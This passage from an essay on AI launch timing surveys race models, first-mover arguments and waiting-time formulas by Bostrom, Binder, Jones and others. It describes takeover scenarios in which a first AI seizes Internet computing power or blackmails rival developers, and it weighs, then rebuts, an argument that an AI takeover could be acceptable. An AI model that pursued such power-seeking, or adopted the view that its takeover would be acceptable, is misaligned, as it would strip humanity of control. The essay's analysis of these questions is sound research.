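Gan discusses a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to cap each leading company's existential risk at a level such as 1% a month. A constant hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e⁻⁰·¹², or about 11%. At that level, launching at once would be as safe as waiting a year in the company's case. A company whose existing models were right at such a cap might therefore gain nothing by delaying the next one, if the next one would end the danger from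 the old ones. But the 1% is a proposed limit, and nobody claims that present systems are that dangerous. If they were, switching them off would be a better option for the company than launching something stronger.

### Growing out of danger

Some writers on economic growth think the background hazard is a reason to speed up. In a 2020 paper, *Existential Risk and Growth*, Leopold Aschenbrenner suggests that humanity may be living in a "time of perils", in which its technology is advanced enough to destroy it but people are not yet rich enough to spend much on safety. He argues that faster growth would raise the risk at first but improve the chances of survival in the long run, and that even a short period of stagnation could be very harmful.

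*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), a later paper with the same title, gives two reasons why faster progress can lower total risk. First, it means less time at each level of technology. If a dangerous stage carries a 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe each year, passing through it in fifty years instead of a hundred lowers the total risk from 9.5% to 4.9%. Second, faster progress makes people richer, and richer societies are willing to give up more for safety. Risk may then rise and later fall as wealth grows, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve.

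The second reason is based on how people value money. Bostrom traces it to work by the economists Robert Hall and Charles Jones on health spending. A second car adds less to someone's life than the first, but an extra year of life remains just as valuable, so people spend a larger share of their income on staying alive as they get richer. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that the sharp rise in research spending on alternative energy may be an example of this shift. It also explains why the argument can hold even when growth makes each year more dangerous. With invented figures, an annual risk of 0.2% for thirty years gives a total risk of 5.8%, which is less than the total from an annual risk of 0.1% for a hundred years.

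If progress stopped, nuclear weapons and the knowledge of how to engineer a virus would still exist. A critic may reply that the hazard might fall almost to zero because nobody would invent new dangerous technologies, but that is plausible only in a world with nothing dangerous in it yet. In a December 2025 revision of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that standing still is no longer safe once any risky technology exists. They find that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

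This is a good argument against permanent stagnation, but a much weaker one for launching a particular AI. The 2024 paper is about speeding up all technology evenly, including protective technology. A launch advances one technology and adds a transition risk that going faster does not reduce.

The growth models also tend to work on a longer timescale. In an EA Forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's paper, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one commenter asked why many of its graphs covered hundreds of years when people who worry about AI mostly think about the next 20 to 100. Another considered it a simple model that should not change anyone's beliefs very much. Aschenbrenner himself accepts that if a larger economy brings much more danger and research yields less and less, an eventual catastrophe may be unavoidable however fast the economy grows.

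### Would an AI takeover destroy the future?

All these comparisons count a failed launch as the loss of nearly everything. Some defenders of rapid AI development object that this treats an AI takeover like an asteroid impact that kills everybody, which might leave no civilisation behind. An AI that killed or overpowered everybody would still exist afterwards and could settle the galaxies that Bostrom had in mind.

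A utilitarian is supposed to care about well-being regardless of species. If the AIs could have good lives, the objection continues, their takeover would be more like one generation succeeding another than like the end of the world. The takeover would be terrible for the people who died, but those people also lose by waiting, since an advanced AI might have saved them from disease and old age. On this view, the usual case for delay depends on a preference for the human species that utilitarianism does not support.

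Even if one counts only people now alive, the objection does not always favour launching. In the company's case, lowering the risk by ten percentage points saves about 820 million lives on average, out of a population of 8.2 billion, while at most 62 million people die during the year of waiting, so the company should still wait. But if ten years of delay only lowered the risk from 2% to 1%, it would save 82 million lives on average while up to 620 million people died. The person-affecting case would then favour launching, assuming that the AI could have prevented most of those deaths.

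The charge of favouring one species does not apply to Bostrom's definition. In his 2013 paper, "humanity" means intelligent life that originated on Earth, and he says our descendants could become something other than *Homo sapiens* without this being a catastrophe. He does count it as a catastrophe if machines without consciousness replace people. Their civilisation might be rich and capable, but nobody would be there to enjoy the wealth. He would also count a future full of minds much less happy than they could have been.

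The dispute therefore depends partly on what the AIs would be like. Supporters of delay argue that an AI that had seized power would probably not care about most of what people value, whereas future generations of humans would share many of our concerns. Their opponents reply that developers train AIs on human writing, and that an AI civilisation could as easily be better than ours as worse. Neither side has much evidence, but that is a poor reason to go ahead with something irreversible. Bostrom argues that people who are unsure what is valuable should preserve their ability to find out, and humans would lose that ability in a takeover but not in a year's delay.

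Another reply is that the case for delay is not purely utilitarian and does not need to be. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who describes the future of humanity as a shared project to which people owe some loyalty. Most moral views also condemn killing everybody, even if the killers would be very happy afterwards. Strict utilitarians can dismiss these reasons, but few people hold that view.

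Even she would need to be very confident about the AIs to prefer launching at once. Suppose that all of the company's risk is from AI takeover, and that an AI civilisation would have half the value of a human one. The year of safety work then saves 5% of the future's expected value instead of 10%, while a background hazard of 0.1% reduces that value by about 0.1%. Launching at once would be better only if a takeover destroyed less than about 1% of the future's value.

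## When does one developer's caution hand the launch to someone worse?

If nobody else can launch, the company gains by spending a year on safety work. If a rival could launch first, the value of waiting depends largely on whether the first launch determines what later ones can do.

### The first-mover effect

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of AI, worked out what would make the first launch decisive. He did so in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Under the first-mover effect, as he defines it, the future of life from Earth depends mainly on the makeup of whichever mind first passes some key threshold of intelligence. This requires two assumptions:

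- If the first AI past the threshold is not "Friendly", Yudkowsky's word for an AI that reliably acts in humanity's interest, it can wipe humanity out.
- If it is Friendly, it can stop a hostile AI from arising or from harming people, or find some other way to keep them safe.

The winner's lead can be short. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI works out how proteins fold three days before its competitor and acquires molecular nanotechnology six hours before its competitor, which may be enough time to disable the other project. In another, an AI absorbs the computing power of the Internet, keeps other AIs from getting it, and then uses economic domination or blackmail to hold back their developers. He points out that our ancestors were only slightly ahead of the chimpanzees' ancestors, yet humans ended up with all the technology.

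Yudkowsky also describes three situations without a first-mover effect. The table lists all four situations and what each means for a careful developer that waits.

| What a dangerous AI can do | What safe AIs can do | What one careful developer's delay does |
|---|---|---|
| The first one can destroy humanity | The first safe one can stop all later dangerous ones | May hand the decisive launch to a rival |
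| The first one can do only limited damage | A majority of safe AIs can protect people from a few dangerous ones | Does serious harm only if it leaves the safe systems outnumbered |
| The first one can do only limited damage | A single safe AI, working with human institutions, can hold off any number of dangerous ones | Does little harm, provided somebody launches a safe one in time |
| Any one can destroy humanity, even if safe AIs try to prevent it | None can stop people from building more | Changes the date of the disaster at most |

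He thought in 2008 that sharp jumps in intelligence were likely, so he planned for the situation in the top row. He admitted he could not calculate this from any confirmed theory, but argued that it was the prudent assumption. An AI designed to stay Friendly through explosive growth should also stay Friendly if it grows slowly, he reasoned, but one designed only for slow growth might not stay Friendly through explosive growth.

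That is a good reason to design for the worst case, but not to launch early, because an assumption that leads to a safer design can also lead to a riskier launch date. If a company hurries because it expects a first-mover effect and there turns out to be none, it has taken a 20% risk for very little benefit.

Yudkowsky concluded that one team has to succeed with Friendly AI on its first attempt, before a less careful team finishes its own AI. Getting it right the first time takes patience, which makes it harder to finish first.

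### The exchange of 2008

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) explained why he had given up his early plans for building an AI and would write no code until he knew how to make one safe. He reported that other developers responded to talk of safety by warning that less careful projects would beat anyone who slowed down. He had once argued this way himself, and he suspected that people who did so could vividly imagine losing to a competitor but could not really imagine killing everyone by mistake.

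Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, replied in the comments that putting safety first was itself risky. He expected the safety problem to take longer to solve than the first powerful AI would take to build, and he expected people who worked on safety without a concrete design to miss important things. So a team that insisted on finishing the safety work would probably not be the first to build powerful AI.

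Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, answered that there was no point in arriving sooner unless the team knew its plan would lead to a good outcome. If it left out safety, it was "just working for destruction". Yudkowsky agreed, comparing the problem to a sheer blank wall. He told Legg that nobody was grading him on a curve, since a design much better than everyone else's can still kill everyone.

Legg was not persuaded. Most of the AI researchers he talked to thought worrying about safety was nuts, so he thought it might not be hard to do better than them. If somebody was going to set off a superintelligent machine, he preferred one that would "only probably kill us" to one that almost certainly would. He wanted to maximise the safety of the first powerful AI, since that was likely to be the one that mattered.

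Nesov then conceded that if doom is 99.9% probable and somebody knows their plan has a better than 1% chance of working, they should carry it out. But he asked how Legg knew that any hurried plan had a chance at all, and whether this was just wishful thinking. Both sides therefore agreed that a less dangerous launch can be worth making to prevent a more dangerous one. They disagreed about whether a hurried design by people who cared about safety would be less likely to fail than any other.

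A later commenter, Kingreaper, raised an option the others had missed. If one team finishes the safety work when another is about to finish the AI, they may be able to combine their work. A careful developer could then reduce the danger without launching anything, by giving its safety methods to whoever is ahead. This would work only if the methods fitted the other team's design and that team was willing to use them.

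### The power to contain a rival

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, calls the developer's predicament the deployment problem. A developer may cause a global catastrophe by moving too fast, but if it moves too slowly, someone less cautious may cause one instead. He compares this to a race through a minefield in which a single mine can kill all the runners. He hopes that cautious developers and governments will together always have enough power to contain the incautious ones. They might do this by preventing a dangerous launch, or by stopping a dangerous system from causing a catastrophe after it launches.

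On this view, which side is stronger matters more than who is first. The company can safely wait if other equally careful developers could contain a reckless launch without its help. But if all the careful developers stopped building AI, careless ones would probably have the most powerful systems.

This gives a developer more reason to keep developing than to launch. A company that holds a finished system in reserve can use it under close supervision to find and patch security holes, and can launch at short notice if it learns that the rival is about to. But some ways of containing dangerous AIs require safe ones to be widely used. Dangerous AIs would find it harder to break into computers, make money or gain allies if equally capable safe ones were already at work everywhere. Holding a system in reserve also fails if the rival launches without warning.

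### A break-even condition

The company's original figures showed that waiting was better if the rival had less than a one-in-three chance of going first. A general version of that calculation makes it easier to see what the answer depends on. (It is only an illustration, and the figures are still invented.) Let

- a be the risk of catastrophe if the company launches now,
- b be the risk of its own launch after the delay,
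- c be the risk of the rival's launch, and
- q be the probability that the rival goes first if the company waits.

Waiting then carries a total risk of qc + (1 − q)b, so delay raises the risk when

qc + (1 − q)b > a.

If the rival's system is more dangerous than the company's would be after the delay, this is the same as q > (a − b)/(c − b). With the company's figures, the threshold is again one third, but it changes a great deal with other values.

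| Launch now (a) | Launch after the delay (b) | Rival's launch (c) | Delay raises the risk if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 40% | 33% |
| 20% | 10% | 80% | 14% |
| 20% | 10% | 25% | 67% |
| 20% | 2% | 40% | 47% |
| 20% | 18% | 40% | 9% |
| 20% | 10% | 20% or less | never |

The less a delay reduces the risk, the harder it is to defend. If a year's work lowers the risk only from 20% to 18%, waiting is a mistake even when the rival has just a 10% chance of launching first. If the work nearly eliminates the risk, waiting is right until that chance reaches nearly 50%.

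The bottom row is the most useful one in practice. If the rival's system is no more dangerous than the company's own is today, waiting leads to a risk of either 10% or at most 20%, so it cannot be worse than launching now. Even a company that is quite certain a rival will launch first has no reason to hurry unless it also believes the rival's launch would be worse, and competitors easily believe that about each other.

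The formula also shows where Legg and Nesov disagreed. Legg thought a team that put safety first would almost certainly lose the race, which puts q close to one. The condition then reduces to c > a, so the only remaining question is whether the hurried design is safer than the competitor's. Nesov doubted that there was any real difference between the two designs.

This reasoning depends on two assumptions. The first is that the company's launch stops the rival's. Suppose it might not, and that if the company stands aside, the rival launches alone at a risk of 40%. The total risk if the company launches is then between 20%, if its launch is certain to stop the rival, and the 52% calculated earlier, if its launch has no effect. Launching and standing aside are equally dangerous when the launch has a 37.5% chance of stopping the rival (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.625 × 0.4 = 0.4). If the chance is smaller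 than that, standing aside is safer, even though the company considers the rival twice as dangerous as itself.

The same doubt applies to the rival's launch. If going first does not settle the outcome, a carelessly built system that survives its first months may later face competition from a better one, so the cautious company loses less by coming second.

The other assumption is that the rival moves at a fixed pace whatever the company does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this. It argues against the view that each side in a contest to build human-level AI does best by racing, whatever the other does, as in a prisoner's dilemma. One of its objections is that racing makes the opponent more likely to race too. If so, a developer that hurries to stay ahead of a rival creates part of the danger it is trying to avoid.

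In the formula, q would then depend on what the rival sees the company doing. Suppose the rival has a 50% chance of going first if it thinks the company is rushing towards a launch, but a 25% chance if it sees the company holding back. Waiting carries a risk of 25% in the first case, which makes it look like a mistake, but 17.5% in the second, which makes it the better choice. A rival that had thought itself beaten might instead speed up when it saw an opening. Whether waiting is safer therefore depends partly on which response is more likely, and a developer overlooks this if it treats the rival's schedule as fixed.

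### How competition makes launches more dangerous

The danger of the rival's system may not be fixed either. Carl Shulman, another participant in the 2008 discussion, wrote that cutting precautions because a competitor is even more reckless "is not wrong", but goes wrong when people apply the argument in a biased way. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models what happens when n teams competing to build the first powerful AI all reason like this.

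Each team has a capability x, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow it down, so its score is x − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team therefore values a rival's success as much as its own when e is 0 and considers it as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

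In this model, a team's caution can hand the launch to a less careful team. A team with a capability of 1.5 that takes every precaution scores 0.5. A weaker team with a capability of 0.8 that sets its safety at 0.2 scores 0.6 and wins, and its AI has an 80% chance of causing a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium under three states of knowledge. In a Nash equilibrium, no team would gain by changing only its own choices.

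Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. This could happen if teams know their budget and staff but not how hard the problem is. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Beating an equally careful rival is worth s − s(1 − e), or se, so the team's expected gain is seε/μ. In the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is more dangerous, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en). If this value is more than 1, every team takes full precautions.

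Now suppose that every team knows every other team's capability. The strongest team always wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the runner-up, Δ. To draw level with a leader whose safety is s, the runner-up would have to lower its own safety to s − Δ. Winning would then be worth s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win would be worth s(1 − e). These are equal when s = Δ/e, so the leader can be that safe without tempting the runner-up to undercut it. With full enmity (e = 1) and a lead of 0.3, the leader's safety is 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%.

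In the intermediate case, each team knows only its own capability. Weaker teams then take more risks than stronger ones. The table gives the probability of disaster from the paper's formulas when μ is 2, which means that dropping every precaution helps a team as much as a gain in capability equal to half the full range.

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
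|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, knowledge makes the race more dangerous. Two teams that know nothing have no reason to gamble, because neither can tell that it is behind. A team that knows it is weak does have a reason, but it wins only if all the others are weak too. When everything is public, the leader cuts corners whenever the runner-up is close, which happens more often than every team being weak. The ranking of the last two columns reverses when enmity is low and skill counts for little. It is then safer for everyone to know everything than for each team to know only about itself. In this model, knowing nothing is always at least as safe as either.

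Reducing enmity always helps, because neither side has much to gain from a gamble if each would be nearly as pleased by the other's success as by its own. It is easy to imagine states having the opposite attitude. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials who find it unacceptable to lag behind a rival could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of the technology.

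Extra competitors usually make things worse. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a similar, more recent result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, that splitting an industry's fixed pool of resources among more firms puts more of the pool into speed. But in the 2013 model, extra teams can help. If skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, a larger field makes a weak and desperate winner less likely. With μ at 10 and full enmity, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%.

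For the company, the main lesson is about c. All the teams in this model have the same values and take the risks that their position in the race makes worthwhile, so none is reckless by character. A developer who thinks a rival is worse may be facing a rival who has made the same calculation about them. The percentages should be treated with caution, though, because they depend on the assumptions that each team chooses its safety level once, cannot react to what the others do, and judges the risk of its own system correctly, and that the first AI decides everything.

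### When rivals can see and respond

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has since tested some of this on people, who played a simplified race and could choose safe or unsafe development. Their general taste for risk did not significantly predict their later unsafe choices once the analysis controlled for their position in the race and the history of play. Their position, their early choices and their rivals' moves mattered more. Unsafe play also persisted when the personal risk was high. This fits the idea that teams gamble because they know they are behind. But the players risked only a payoff in a game, and a board that risks everyone's lives might be more careful.

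There is less support for the general claim that information is dangerous. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change their development speed at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than capability does at full speed. While the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, a disaster could happen at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. Each firm earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's grows.

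What the firms do depends on how dangerous racing is. In one of the paper's examples, safety moves at half the firms' top speed, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety, each firm's profits grow faster by 0.5. If the hazard of racing (averaged in a suitable way) is below 0.5, racing is worth it even for the two firms jointly, and they cannot sustain a permanent slowdown. If one firm slows to the pace of safety while its rival keeps racing, its profits grow more slowly by 1. If the hazard is above 1, a firm does better to slow down, at least for a while, even when its rival races, so both firms always racing cannot be an equilibrium.

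When the hazard is between 0.5 and 1, either racing or restraint can last. At a hazard of 0.9, both firms would be better off moving at the pace of safety, and they will do so if each expects the other to. But if the leader slows down while its rival keeps racing, and then has to resume the race, it ends up with 0.3396 times its initial profit instead of 0.3448. This loss of about 1.5% is enough to make the leader race. The technology is the same in both cases, so whether restraint hands the lead to someone who will abuse it depends here on what the firms expect of each other.

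Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm can hide its progress for some time before it deploys a model. A longer delay before the rival finds out lets a firm build a larger lead in secret, which makes it more tempting to abandon restraint. At intermediate levels of danger, restraint survives only if the delay is short enough. At high levels, it can survive a delay of any length, though a race is also possible. Knowing more about a rival therefore makes restraint easier in this model, the reverse of the 2013 result.

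The two results can both be right because the models let developers use information about their rivals in different ways. In *Racing to the Precipice*, each team chooses once, so it can use what it learns about the others only to judge how much risk it needs to take. In the newer model, firms can respond to what they see, so each knows that trying to pull ahead will soon start a race. The newer model is more realistic on this point, because real developers can watch and respond to each other. But an irreversible launch is a single choice, and a company that learned only in the last few weeks before launch that a rival was level with it would be closer to the situation in the older model.

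In the newer model, the danger depends on how far the leading capability is ahead of safety, whichever firm is leading, so neither firm is more careless than the other. The model can therefore help estimate whether a rival would press on, but not how much worse the rival's system would be, which the company also cares about. It also assumes that firms care about catastrophe only because it would end their profits. If they gave weight to other people's losses, restraint would be easier to sustain.

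### If nobody can control the first system

All the arguments for going first assume that a careful developer's launch would probably turn out well. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares deny this in *Aligned to whom?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say that nobody can yet give an AI any particular goals, so whoever builds a superintelligence first will not control it. They argue that believing the first builder gets to decide what to do with it would lead the world into "a suicide race".

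In the break-even condition, this is the claim that a is close to one. If a is 100%, the left-hand side can never exceed it, so delay cannot raise the risk. If a is 95% and the rival's launch would certainly kill everyone, waiting can raise the risk by at most five percentage points, however likely the rival is to go first. It can lower the risk by far more if the time leads to a real solution. If the delay brought the company's own risk down to 50%, waiting would be right unless the rival had more than a 90% chance of going first. But if b stays near one as well, the company's delay is harmless but nearly useless, because the rival's launch would kill everyone anyway. That is why Yudkowsky and Soares ask for an international ban rather than more caution at one company.

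This is a large change from 2008, when Yudkowsky wrote that halting a dangerous technology tended to need unanimous cooperation, which he called unworkable. He preferred to have one capable team develop it first. He still believes in the first-mover effect and thinks the first superintelligence would settle everything, but he no longer sees a team that could make it safe.

The objection is right that a developer can launch first and still fail to control its system. A superintelligence that nobody controlled might well prevent the rival's launch by causing an existential catastrophe itself. How far this weakens the case for going first depends on the size of a, and people who have studied the question disagree enormously about it. If a company's risk really is 20%, that figure already accounts for the objection. The objection is still a reason to ask where the 20% came from, because a developer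 that puts its risk at 20% when it is really 95% will think itself the safer choice and launch.

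## How long should a developer wait?

So far the company has chosen between launching today and waiting a year, but it could also wait three months or ten years. It should stop waiting when another month of safety work removes less risk than another month of delay adds.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) suggests, as a rough rule, that delaying superintelligent AI tends to lower total existential risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all other risks combined, and to raise it if AI risk is comparatively low. The rule leaves out how quickly AI risk falls during the delay, which matters just as much. If safety work has stalled, postponing a launch gains nothing, even if the launch carries a 50% risk.

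### The simplest model

Binder (2021) combines these elements in a model that Bostrom describes as minimalist. The world faces a constant background hazard of L a year. If the developer launches at time t, the transition risk is p = p₀e⁻ʳᵗ, where p₀ is the risk of launching today and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. The launch either makes humanity permanently safe or destroys it. The developer aims only to maximise the chance that humanity reaches safety.

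The world survives until time t with probability e⁻ᴸᵗ, and the launch then succeeds with probability 1 − p, so the overall chance of success is

S(t) = e⁻ᴸᵗ(1 − p).

Waiting a little longer has two effects. Safety work lowers the transition risk at the rate rp. Meanwhile the background hazard may destroy a world in which the launch would have succeeded, which costs L(1 − p). Differentiating S gives the same two terms:

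dS/dt = e⁻ᴸᵗ[rp − L(1 − p)].

Waiting helps as long as rp is larger than L(1 − p). The developer should launch when they are equal, which happens when

p = L/(L + r).

If the background hazard is 0.1% a year (the rough figure from the discussion of delay without rivals) and the transition risk falls by 10% a year, then r is −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, and the threshold is about 1%. When the transition risk is 1%, another year's work removes a tenth of it, or 0.1 percentage points, while a year of background hazard adds the same amount.

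The threshold varies a great deal with both inputs.

| Background hazard | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk halves every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% a year | 1.0% | 0.09% | 0.01% |
| 0.1% a year | 9.0% | 0.9% | 0.14% |
| 1% a year | 50% | 8.7% | 1.4% |

The starting risk affects how long it takes to reach the threshold, but not the threshold itself. The company's risk starts at 20% and halves every year, so without a rival the company should wait about seven years and launch when the risk is 0.14%.

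A developer whose safety work is slow should accept a higher risk than one whose work is fast, because it gains less by waiting. If safety work achieves nothing, r is zero and the threshold is 100%, so the developer should launch immediately however dangerous the system is. Under a constant hazard, a catastrophe is certain eventually, and any chance of escaping it is better than none.

That conclusion follows from the assumptions, but it is a reason to doubt them. The background hazard might fall without the AI, for example through better defences against pandemics. The model also gives no value to the time before the launch. At 0.1% a year, the world would last a thousand years on average without the AI, and most people would value those years. These problems matter much less when safety work is making good progress, because in the model it is then best to launch only when the AI's risk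 is low.

The right value of L also depends on whose survival the developer cares about. A government that sees a 1% yearly chance of its own destruction in a war might set L at 1%, even if humanity as a whole faces only a 0.1% yearly risk. If the risk from deploying the AI falls by 10% a year, the government would launch when that risk reached 8.7%, while the rest of the world would want it to wait until the risk reached 0.9%.

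### Counting the lives of people alive now

Bostrom's 2026 paper asks a different question, which is when a launch would give people alive today the longest lives on average. He begins with a choice between launching now and never launching. The average person has about 40 years left. He assumes that after a successful launch, medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it increases life expectancy when

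(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%.

The 97% figure depends heavily on the assumption that success would bring rejuvenation. If success raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. The 97% figure also comes from comparing launching with never launching, so it doesn't justify launching at such a risk when a developer could wait and make the system safer.

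Bostrom's next model allows for waiting. It uses four quantities:

- p₀ is the risk that launching today kills everyone.
- r is the rate at which safety work reduces that risk, as in Binder's model.
- m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, which is 1/40, or 2.5%.
- m₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, which is 1/1,400, or about 0.07%.

A person's expected remaining life has two parts. One is the time they live before the launch. The other is the chance that they are still alive at the launch, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds and by 1,400 years. The launch date that maximises the total is

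t* = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)].

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time to launch is immediately. The formula is equivalent to launching once the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). This threshold is almost the same as Binder's, but it uses the yearly chance that a person dies instead of the yearly chance that humanity dies out. If the inputs don't change, the threshold stays fixed, so a developer who repeats the calculation every year will not keep putting off the launch.

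If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the expression in brackets is about 2.7, and the developer should wait 9.4 years. By then the risk is about 19%. The company, whose 20% risk halves every year, should wait 2.6 years, when its risk is 3.4%.

In Bostrom's model, the recommended wait is longest when safety improves at a moderate rate. With a starting risk of 50%, the model recommends launching at once if the risk falls by 1% a year, waiting 9.4 years if it falls by 10%, and waiting 3.9 years if it falls by 50%. When progress is very slow, too many people would die before the system became much safer, and when it is fast, a short wait is enough to remove most of the risk.

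The best date also depends on a person's age and health. In the 50% case, by the formula, someone with ten years left to live would want to wait about four months and launch at a 48% risk, while someone with sixty years left would want to wait 13 years and launch at a 13% risk. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, since people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and often cannot wait.

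Better medicine would have the opposite effect. If doctors found a way to slow ageing without superintelligence, the case for an early launch would be considerably weaker, even if the treatment did nothing to make the AI safer. With a remaining life expectancy of 200 years instead of 40, the formula gives a wait of 24 years and a launch at about 4%.

### Discounting, quality of life and risk aversion

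The formula treats every year of life as equally valuable, whether it comes next year or in a thousand years. Bostrom relaxes this assumption in three steps. The table below shows the results for the 50% case, with each row adding to the one above.

| What the calculation includes | Wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 9.4 years | 19% |
| Future years discounted by 3% a year | 11.3 years | 15% |
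| Life after a successful launch is twice as good | 6.7 years | 25% |
| Mild risk aversion | 8.4 years | 21% |

Discounting future years makes people more cautious about launching because it reduces the value of the long life they could gain more than the value of the remaining life they would risk. At 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years today, while one of 40 years is worth about 18. A successful launch would therefore make life less than twice as valuable, compared with 35 times as valuable without discounting. If the risk were 50% and safety work made no progress, someone who did not discount would launch, but someone who discounted at 3% never would.

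The prospect of a better life after launch is a reason to hurry, but it can justify only so much risk. With 3% discounting and a risk that falls by 10% a year, even an infinitely better life would justify launching only once the risk is down to about 34%. Above that level, another year of work raises the chance of reaching the better life by more than that year's deaths lower it. When the improvement is large enough, discounting switches from favouring delay to favouring an earlier launch, because impatient people dislike waiting for something much better.

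Risk aversion, by contrast, lengthens the wait. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once. He represents this aversion with a standard measure from economics, in which 0 means indifference to risk and higher numbers mean more caution. He sets it at 0.26, based on research into how people value health and length of life. That value adds less than two years to the wait.

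Risk aversion matters far more when the benefit is money. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (a 2023 working paper, published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024), the economist Charles Jones asks how long society should run an AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance of ending humanity each year it runs.

Like the growth models discussed earlier, Jones's model assumes that richer people will give up a larger share of their income to stay alive. He estimates that a year of life for an average American is worth about $250,000, or roughly six times a year's consumption. In his model, society should run the AI until that multiple reaches the ratio of the growth rate to the yearly risk, which is 10 here. How soon the multiple reaches 10 depends on risk aversion.

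| Risk aversion | Years of running the AI | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If the risk is 2% a year, the target multiple is 5. Americans have already passed that, so society should not run the AI at all. Raising the risk from 1% to 2% cuts the time society should run the AI from forty years to zero, even at the lowest level of risk aversion in the table. Jones acknowledges making up both risk figures for illustration.

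*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) has a similar result for a risk that builds up as consumption grows. When risk aversion is above 1, society should tolerate very little existential risk, however much AI speeds up growth, but it can tolerate much more when risk aversion is 1 or below.

These results are consistent with Bostrom's. In Jones's model, even infinite wealth has only limited value when risk aversion is above 1, but technology that extends life is an exception. Life extension and extinction both change how long people live, so the prospect of longer lives can justify a much larger gamble than wealth can. Bostrom's case for launching rests mostly on longer lives, and would be far weaker if the AI could only make people rich.

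Jones's model also leaves out safety work, so it cannot show how long to wait before launching. Houlden (2024) explains in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* that the model assumes growth stops when the AI is switched off. This makes running the AI look better than it should, because economies grow without it.

### Nine years or thirty-eight?

Binder's and Bostrom's models lead to very different waiting times in the same case. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, Binder's threshold is 0.9%, which takes about 38 years to reach. Under Bostrom's formula, the developer would launch after 9.4 years, at a risk about twenty times higher.

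The system becomes safer at the same rate in both models, so the gap between their answers comes from which losses each includes. In Binder's model, the loss from waiting a year is a 0.1% chance that humanity is destroyed. In Bostrom's, it is the deaths of 2.5% of people, mostly from ordinary causes. From an impersonal view, those deaths are a great loss but not a permanent one, because other people are born and humanity still has its future. From a person-affecting view, each person who dies before the launch has lost more than a thousand years of possible life, and later births don't make up for that.

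This table shows how much the disagreement matters by putting each launch date into both models. The total existential risk includes a background hazard of 0.1% a year.

| Launch date | Total existential risk | People alive today who live to see it | Average further years of life for people alive today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 50% | 100% | 700 |
| After 9.4 years | 19% | 79% | 910 |
| After 38 years | 5% | 39% | 565 |

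Waiting 38 years is by far the safest option for humanity, but it gives people alive today shorter lives on average than an immediate launch with a 50% chance of killing them all, because most would die before they could benefit. Someone who cares only about existing people and someone who cares mainly about the future could therefore accept every number in the table and still disagree by almost three decades about how long to wait.

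Many people care about both the people alive today and future generations. If we add the two measures together and value humanity's whole future as much as 1,400 more years of life for everyone now alive, the best wait is about 16 years, with a launch at 9% risk. If the future is worth ten times that, the best wait is 31 years, with a launch at 2% risk. So even a modest concern for future generations adds years to the delay that Bostrom's formula recommends.

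The 38-year figure assumes that safety work keeps removing a tenth of the remaining risk every year for decades. Bostrom expects progress to be fast at first and then slow down (see the next section), so the figure should not be taken as a forecast. In both models, however, a developer without a rival should not launch while the risk is 50% if a year's work can remove a tenth of it.

### The reception of Bostrom's paper

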